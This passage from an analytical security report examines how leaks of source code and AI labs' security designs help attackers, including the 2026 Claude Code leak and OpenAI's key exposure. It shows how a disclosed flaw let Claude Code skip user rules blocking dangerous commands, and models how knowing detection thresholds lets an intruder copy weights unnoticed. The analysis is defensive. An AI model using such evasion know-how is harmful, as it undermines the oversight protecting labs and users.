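There is less evidence about closed programs. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview, the model it gave to the Glasswing firms, could reconstruct plausible source code from a stripped binary. The company said that the model, when given both the reconstruction and the binary, found flaws in closed-source browsers and operating systems. This is a developer's description of its own product, and it doesn't show how much easier the search would have been with the real source code. The independent tests of AI decompilers described earlier suggest that the source code still helps.

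Attackers can also avoid the closed-source part of a product. In October 2026, according to the security company Dream, Chinese hackers broke into 25 servers by attacking Palo Alto Networks firewalls. The firewalls are proprietary, but the hackers got in through PHP, an open-source programming language that the firewalls use.

Anderson's λ, the factor by which a flaw is harder to find without source code, shows how lower costs change the value of a leak. For each flaw, access to the source code saves an attacker

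```
saving = (λ − 1) × cost with source code
```

Suppose that λ is 5, the top of the range Anderson cites, and that finding an exploit with source code costs $1,279, OpenAI's figure. Finding the same exploit from the binary would cost about $6,400, so the leak would save an attacker about $5,100. A state service would hardly notice the difference, but someone with $2,000 could afford the exploit only with the source code.

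If both costs fall to a tenth, the exploit costs $128 with the source code and $640 without it, and the person with $2,000 can afford either. A leak therefore becomes more valuable to poorer attackers as AI search gets cheaper, then loses that value once they can afford to search binaries too. The real numbers could be very different, because OpenAI's figure is an average from a huge run with a model the public can't use, and nobody has measured λ for AI searches of the same program.

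Attackers can already use AI to search old leaks for vulnerabilities. The 2026 audit of the leaked Windows 2000 code needed only an AI agent and files that had been circulating for 22 years. Anyone who kept a copy can repeat the search whenever a better model comes out. Before AI agents, few people had both the skill and the patience to read millions of lines of obsolete code for mistakes that might survive in current products.

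### Owners can search their own code

A software owner can run the same models on its own code. The owner has the complete current version, while a thief usually has an old or partial copy. The owner can also fix the flaws it finds. During the ten days of OpenAI's kernel search, other contributors patched more than 100 further flaws of the same type and were openly discussing about 300 more.

How much this hurts attackers depends on how many of their flaws the owner also finds. By the formula above, an owner that finds 5% of all the flaws in a program will remove only about 5% of the ones an attacker secretly holds. To remove most of them, the owner would have to search much more thoroughly or use tools similar to the attacker's.

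Owners also have to recognise how serious a flaw is once they find it. F5's engineers had all the source code for BIG-IP, yet they classified CVE-2025-53521 as a denial-of-service flaw until someone used it to take over devices.

Then customers have to install the fixes. The Linux kernel's maintainers repaired the connection flaw in mid-October 2026, but at the end of the month the Linux distributors Ubuntu and Red Hat were still preparing updates. By early November a researcher had seen scans, apparently for vulnerable servers. Johannes Ullrich of the SANS Technology Institute doubted that large organisations would patch all their NGINX servers before exploits appeared. Attackers can study the patches in the meantime, so a burst of AI-assisted repairs can briefly help them.

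### Who gains most

Attackers who know about a flaw may still struggle to exploit it, as the PHP attacks of October 2026 show. TechRadar's *Chinese hackers build PHP2SHELL exploit, use it to root 25 servers* reports hundreds of thousands of attempts within two hours of the flaws' disclosure, and eventually millions. For some time researchers saw no successful break-in, partly because address space layout randomisation made the attack harder. The first confirmed break-ins were on 25 servers. Dream attributes them to Chinese hackers, who combined the PHP attack with a second flaw in Linux. Rapid7's public exploit for NGINX is also awkward to use, because it has to send about 128 GB of traffic and overcome the same defence.

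| Attacker | Main obstacle | Gain from a public source code leak | More useful to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-tier | Finding new flaws in well-defended or hosted products | Small for widely studied software, larger for hosted services | Their own secret theft of current code and bug notes |
| Middling: can build exploits but struggle with binaries | Finding the flaw | Largest | Bug lists, and AI tools that read binaries |
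| Unskilled | Building a working exploit | Almost none without help | Passwords, keys and finished tools |

Middling attackers, including the better criminal gangs, probably gain the most from a public leak, because they struggle to find new flaws and a leak makes that easier. New flaws seem scarce for these gangs, since Charrier and colleagues attributed only nine of the 90 zero-days in 2025 to groups that were after money. Still, the earlier leaks of Windows code produced no confirmed wave of criminal attacks, so even their gain may be modest.

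A top-tier group gains much less from a public leak than from its own theft. By the time code reaches a forum, the owner knows about the loss and may be fixing the flaws, and rivals have the same files. F5's intruders were in its network for at least 12 months. They could compare any code they took in that time with F5's latest notes on unfixed bugs, while its customers had no reason to take extra precautions.

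## What exposure of an AI lab's security design would do

The closest thing to a leak of an AI lab's security design happened on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. Claude Code lets an AI model edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and part of its code determines what the model may do without asking. Version 2.1.88 included a map file that exposed more than 512,000 lines of code. Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals* explains that Anthropic's build tool creates such files by default and that the packaging settings did not exclude this one.

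### What followed the Claude Code leak

Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed human error and said the release had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. By early April, one public copy had more than 84,000 stars and 82,000 forks on GitHub, according to The Hacker News.

Anthropic sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that one of them belonged to a developer whose copy contained none of the leaked code. Anthropic said this "was not intentional" and reduced its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak*. The code remained available. SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability in Claude Code Emerges Days After Source Leak* (2026) reports that two developers had used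 AI agents to recreate the tool within hours and shared the result.

Malware disguised as the leaked code appeared within 24 hours of the leak. It stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and let criminals route their traffic through victims' computers. Trend Micro thinks the same criminals had been spreading it since February under the names of more than 25 software brands, so they only had to add a new name. In the week after the leak, Trend Micro found 104 new repositories using related keywords and confirmed malware in two.

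The criminals needed only the news of the leak to do this harm, so none of the map, open-book or keys views predicts it. Stolen security documents from an AI lab could serve as bait in the same way, and security researchers and the staff of other labs would be among the people most eager to open them.

The leak also revealed the names of five internal packages, and someone soon registered those names on npm, the public registry where programmers download packages. The researcher Clément Dumas warned that whoever owned the names could wait for people trying to compile the leaked code to download the packages, then send them a malicious update. The Hacker News later added that Anthropic itself seemed to have reserved the names to prevent this.

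Some people did search the leaked code for flaws. Within days, the security firm Adversa AI reported that Claude Code could skip rules its users had set to block dangerous commands. The firm had probably read the leaked code, because its report quotes a developer's comment of a kind that the shipped program would not normally contain.

Phoenix Security, which sells security software, was faster still. According to its own account, *Claude Code Critical vulnerability*, it began examining the code on the evening of the leak and reported a flaw to Anthropic at 21:13 UTC. It used AI models, including Anthropic's own, to narrow about 100 suspected flaws to three it considered confirmed. Less than eight hours after the report, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design. The flaw received a CVE number on 6 April, but the US vulnerability database lists it as disputed (NVD's *CVE-2026-35022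 Detail*).

Both firms probably needed less time than the person who found the Windows bitmap flaw in 2004, or not much more, and Phoenix Security used AI for much of its reading. This supports the map view's claim that source code speeds up the search for flaws. But neither firm reported a victim, and both sell services to people who worry about such flaws.

Some reports also credit the leak with revealing a flaw that was already public. NCT, a news site, gave Adversa's finding the number CVE-2026-21852, which does not appear in the SecurityWeek article that NCT cites. That number belongs to a different flaw, which could let a malicious project collect a user's access keys. The official record, MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026), dates from 21 January 2026, ten weeks before the leak. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and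 Vanunu, 2026), written for the security firm Check Point, also described the flaw before the leak, on 25 February.

### Security advisories before and after the leak

Anthropic announces flaws in Claude Code through advisories on GitHub. The site goard, which displays information from GitHub, listed 30 of them on 21 July 2026. Anthropic had published eight of these in the 112 days since the leak and nine in the 112 days before it, so the number did not rise.

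The leak can't have revealed all eight flaws. CVELogic, a vulnerability tracker, shows that Anthropic had fixed three of them before version 2.1.88, so somebody must have found those three before the leak. stack.watch's *Anthropic Claude Code* links a fourth to Claude's desktop application. At least two of the other four were present in the leaked version, according to the version ranges in OSV and vuln.today.

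| Flaw | Advisory published | Affected versions | Could the leak have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35603 | 17 April | Before 2.1.75 | No |
| CVE-2026-39861 | 20 April | Before 2.1.64 | No |
| CVE-2026-40068 | 24 April | 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | No |
| CVE-2026-44470 | 6 May | Desktop application | Unlikely |
| CVE-2026-44467 | 6 May | Unclear | Possibly |
| CVE-2026-54316 | 13 June | Unclear | Possibly |
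| CVE-2026-46406 | 25 June | 2.1.59 to 2.1.127 | Possibly |
| CVE-2026-55607 | 25 June | 2.1.38 to 2.1.162 | Possibly |

If nine advisories were normal for such a period and the leak had doubled that to 18, the Poisson formula gives less than a 1% chance of seeing eight or fewer. A doubling of published advisories within four months therefore looks unlikely. But published advisories are an imperfect measure of what readers found, for several reasons:

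- The code was not fully secret before. BeyondMachines reports a similar map file exposure in February 2025, before any of the 30 advisories. Outside developers had also reverse-engineered the tool, according to Axios.
- Advisories can appear long after a fix. One from February 2026 describes a flaw fixed in version 1.0.111, which also fixed a flaw that Anthropic had announced the previous October. Flaws that readers of the leak found in April might not have been public by July.
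- The list is incomplete. It omits the disputed CVE-2026-35022, and another tracker, *Anthropics claude-code Vulnerabilities*, counted 34 CVEs by June. Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets* mentions a researcher who accused Anthropic of quietly fixing two more.
- Researchers were studying AI coding tools in general. In May 2026 the security firm AIR found the same serious flaw in Claude Code and three competing tools, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026). The competitors' code had not been part of the leak.

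Infections are even harder to attribute. On the morning of the leak, attackers put malware into Axios, a package for making web requests. Anyone who installed or updated Claude Code through npm during a roughly three-hour period may have received it. A programmer whose passwords were stolen that week could easily have blamed the leaked code.

More problems have come to light since July, though nothing ties them to the leak. Cybernews describes a serious flaw in the desktop version's preview pane, and *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox redirect an* (rulestack, 2026) describes another flaw in November. Root.cz's *Rozšíření Claude Code pro VSCode instalovalo SSH backdoor* reports that one version of the official Claude Code extension for VS Code gave attackers a way to log in to users' machines.

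No Claude Code flaw was in the KEV catalog by June. So far, the leak therefore resembles the Windows leaks, in that people quickly found a few flaws but no attack on a victim has been confirmed to use them.

### The keys in OpenAI's repositories

By mid-May the TanStack malware had reached two OpenAI employees' machines and, through them, a limited set of the company's code repositories. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the thieves took some credentials but no other information or code. Press reports that OpenAI source code was stolen therefore go further than the company's account.

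The repositories also contained the keys and certificates that OpenAI uses to sign its applications for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. OpenAI did not say that the thieves had copied them, but it decided to replace them all as a precaution. It announced this on 13 May but set the revocation of the old macOS certificate for 12 June, because revoking it immediately could have stopped people from installing genuine OpenAI applications.

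Mac users had a second layer of protection during those 30 days. By default, macOS blocks downloaded applications that Apple has not checked, or "notarised". OpenAI arranged a block on new notarisations under the old certificate. A thief could still have signed a fake ChatGPT application, but the victim would have had to override a warning to open it. Nvidia's stolen certificates were more dangerous because Windows accepted new drivers signed with them.

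OpenAI found no malware signed with its certificates and no misuse of the stolen credentials. It reported this while the old macOS certificate was still valid, so it could not rule out later abuse.

OpenAI's account also reveals a small part of its security design. After the attack on Axios in March, the company began introducing a setting that makes a programmer's computer refuse packages published too recently, since people often discover malicious packages within days. The two infected machines did not have the setting yet.

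Publishing this probably did OpenAI little harm. An attacker who knows about the delay can hide malware in a package and wait, but each day of waiting gives other people a chance to notice the malware. A list of the machines that still lacked the setting would have helped an attacker much more, because knowing where a defence is missing is often more useful than knowing that it exists.

### Five parts of a lab's security design

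A lab's security design is the set of measures that protect its models, code and internal systems, along with the documents, settings and programs that record those measures. Its main purpose is usually to protect a model's weights, the numbers set during training, because anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

The table below is an inference from earlier cases, only one of which happened at an AI lab. The last two columns are rough judgements.

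| Part of the design | Closest case | Time to replace | Likely gain to an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials and keys | OpenAI, 2026: credentials stolen, signing keys exposed | Hours or days, or about a month if users must update | Immediate access, until the lab replaces them |
| Flaws in internal software | Mozilla, 2014–2015: an intruder read private bug reports | Days or weeks for most flaws, up to a year for the hardest | Large while the flaws remain open |
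| Location of valuable assets | Cloudflare, 2023: thieves copied details of its backups and network | Weeks to move data, years to move a data centre | Moderate: less searching once inside |
| Detection and monitoring rules | CrowdSec, 2026: the code revealed its reporting thresholds | Minutes for a threshold, a year or more for a new system | Large for a patient intruder |
| Staff procedures | Electronic Arts, 2021: thieves deceived a help desk | Weeks or months, including training | Moderate: more convincing impersonation |

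**Credentials** are the easiest part to judge, because a lab can replace most of them in days, as GitHub did. The main uncertainty is how soon the lab would learn of the theft. CrowdSec found out after 117 days, so even if it had then replaced everything in two days, the exposure would have lasted 119 days.

Leaked source code for internal software would tell outsiders more than it does for Windows or Claude Code, because they usually have no copy of the program. But they would find it harder to check a suspected flaw. Phoenix Security could test its suspicions on Claude Code itself, which anyone can download, and still ended up in a dispute with Anthropic over whether it had found a vulnerability. Someone with only a lab's design documents would have to guess how the real system behaves, or get inside to test it and risk setting off an alarm. A leaked list of confirmed, unfixed flaws would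 remove most of that difficulty.

Knowing where assets are stored mainly helps someone who has already broken in. A large company has thousands of repositories and storage systems, and an intruder who opens the wrong ones wastes time and may draw attention. According to Trend Micro, the Claude Code leak revealed Anthropic's internal names for several models. An intruder could search a network for those names. Anthropic had built a feature into Claude Code to keep such names out of its employees' public work, so it evidently wanted them hidden, though perhaps for commercial reasons.

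The leak also exposed a defence against distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's output. Claude Code could insert fake tool descriptions into its traffic, so that a competitor who copied the traffic would also copy misleading data. A competitor who has read the code can look for the fakes and remove them. Anthropic can change how the fakes look, but it first has to know that someone is removing them.

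Detection rules, like anti-cheat checks, are easier to avoid once an attacker knows them. Suppose a lab's system raises an alarm when an account copies more than 50 GB in a day. A thief who knows this could take 49 GB a day and remove a 1,000 GB file in three weeks. The lab can change the limit in minutes, but if it sets the limit too low, its own researchers will often set off the alarm. A limit on total copying over several months would be harder to avoid, even for someone who knew about it.

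Staff procedures are hard to keep secret because every employee has to know them. Lapsus$ talked its way past help desks without any known leak of the desks' instructions. A caller with a leaked manual could still learn which questions to expect, whom to name and when the usual staff are away. A lab can make this knowledge much less useful by requiring a physical security key for every account reset, since a caller can't get the key from a manual.

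### How the parts help an intruder together

A thief who wants a lab's weights has to get in, find them, gain permission to read them and copy them out, and may be noticed at any point. If the intrusion takes *k* steps and the lab has the same chance *d* of noticing each one, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

```
P(unnoticed) = (1 − d)^k
```

The following numbers are invented:

| What the intruder knows | Steps | Chance of detection at each step | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
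|---|---|---|---|
| Neither the location nor the rules | 20 | 10% | 12% |
| Where the weights are | 8 | 10% | 43% |
| The detection rules | 20 | 2% | 67% |
| Both | 8 | 2% | 85% |

In this example, two documents that reveal no password or software flaw raise the thief's chance of success from about one in eight to more than four in five. If the lab learns of the leak and changes its detection rules, the chance falls to 43%, even if it doesn't move the weights.

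The formula treats the steps as independent, but a monitoring system that misses an intruder's first action may miss similar actions for the same reason. An alarm also helps only if the lab responds before the thief finishes. Still, the example shows why judging each document separately can underestimate the harm from a leak, and why detection rules may be the best thing to fix first.

### Where a lab is better placed than a software vendor

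A lab can repair its internal systems without waiting for millions of customers, and changing an internal password, storage system or alarm protects the lab as soon as the change takes effect. The worst delays in the earlier cases, with Nvidia's and MSI's keys, involved machines that belonged to other people.

AI companies do not have this advantage with the products they distribute. After AIR reported the flaw in four coding tools, Anthropic and OpenAI released fixes. Microsoft had not released one by September, and Google had stopped supporting its tool instead of fixing it, which left existing copies exposed. A leak about such a product would resemble the Windows cases more than a leak about the lab's own network would.

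A lab can also add defences that don't depend on secrecy. It can require two people to approve any copying of the weights, or limit how much data can physically leave the machines that store them. An outsider who reads about these defences in a leaked document still has to get past them, and may even be discouraged from attacking if they had hoped for something easier.

But these advantages only help a lab that notices the leak. Anthropic learned of its mistake within hours because a researcher announced it on X. An intruder who quietly copies design documents gives no such warning. A lab with intruders as patient as F5's would keep relying on alarms the intruders had already studied.

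### Why the earlier cases may understate the danger

Most of the evidence from leaks concerns widely used products. Many people attack a vendor's customers, so a large increase in attacks might appear in the statistics. A lab's internal software has one owner and would rarely receive a CVE number, so a successful attack on it might never be cataloged.

The number of events would also be tiny. Suppose that five labs each have a 2% chance per year of losing a model's weights. Over three years, the chance that none of them does is

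```
0.98^15 ≈ 74%
```

If leaks of security designs tripled the yearly risk to 6%, the chance would still be 0.94¹⁵, or about 40%. Three quiet years would therefore be weak evidence that such leaks are harmless, even if every theft became public. (The rates are invented, and real attackers might target several labs in one campaign.)

The likely attackers also differ. A leading model would interest the state services that already steal source code, and they can spend months on a single target. They may learn little from a public leak of Windows source code because they can already study Windows itself, but they can't have studied a lab's internal network unless they have already had access to it.

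Swire's model also gives a lab more reason for secrecy than it gives a vendor of mass-market software, because someone probing a lab's network gets fewer attempts and may lose access after the first mistake.

A theft of weights is also permanent, because a lab can't stop a stolen model from working on someone else's computers. A vendor can tolerate a few successful attacks while it prepares a patch, but a lab's attacker may need only one success.

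A lab could get better evidence by hiring several teams of equally skilled testers to try to reach a dummy file of weights, and giving the design documents to only half of them. The difference in their success rates and times would show how much the documents helped. Giving different teams different documents would also show which parts of the design most need protection. With only a few teams, the results would be very uncertain, but still less uncertain than conclusions drawn from an analogy with Windows.

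### What RAND's security levels make public

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to attack a lab and defines five levels of security. A lab at the first level can probably stop amateurs. One at the third can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and one at the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The report recommends measures for each level, such as storing the weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access to them.

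Anyone planning a theft can read all this. RAND evidently judged that a shared standard would help labs more than a list of attacks would help thieves, who presumably knew most of them already. The publication therefore suggests that a lab could disclose its general aims and types of defence with little harm, which would also let outsiders criticise them.

RAND's publication of its security levels is much weaker evidence about the effects of exposing the details of a lab's security design. The levels don't show which server stores a particular model, which alarm has a gap or which recommended measure a lab has postponed. Even a lab's statement that it meets the third level reveals some weakness, since it implies that a determined state service could probably get in. A state service is likely to assume that anyway, but it would still have to find out how to get in.

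A lab that aims for the highest security levels also has to plan for attackers who recruit its employees, who may know much of the design. It therefore can't count on keeping the design secret from the attackers it fears most. It can still keep its alarm thresholds confidential and change them often, so that what a recruited employee reports may be out of date within a few months.
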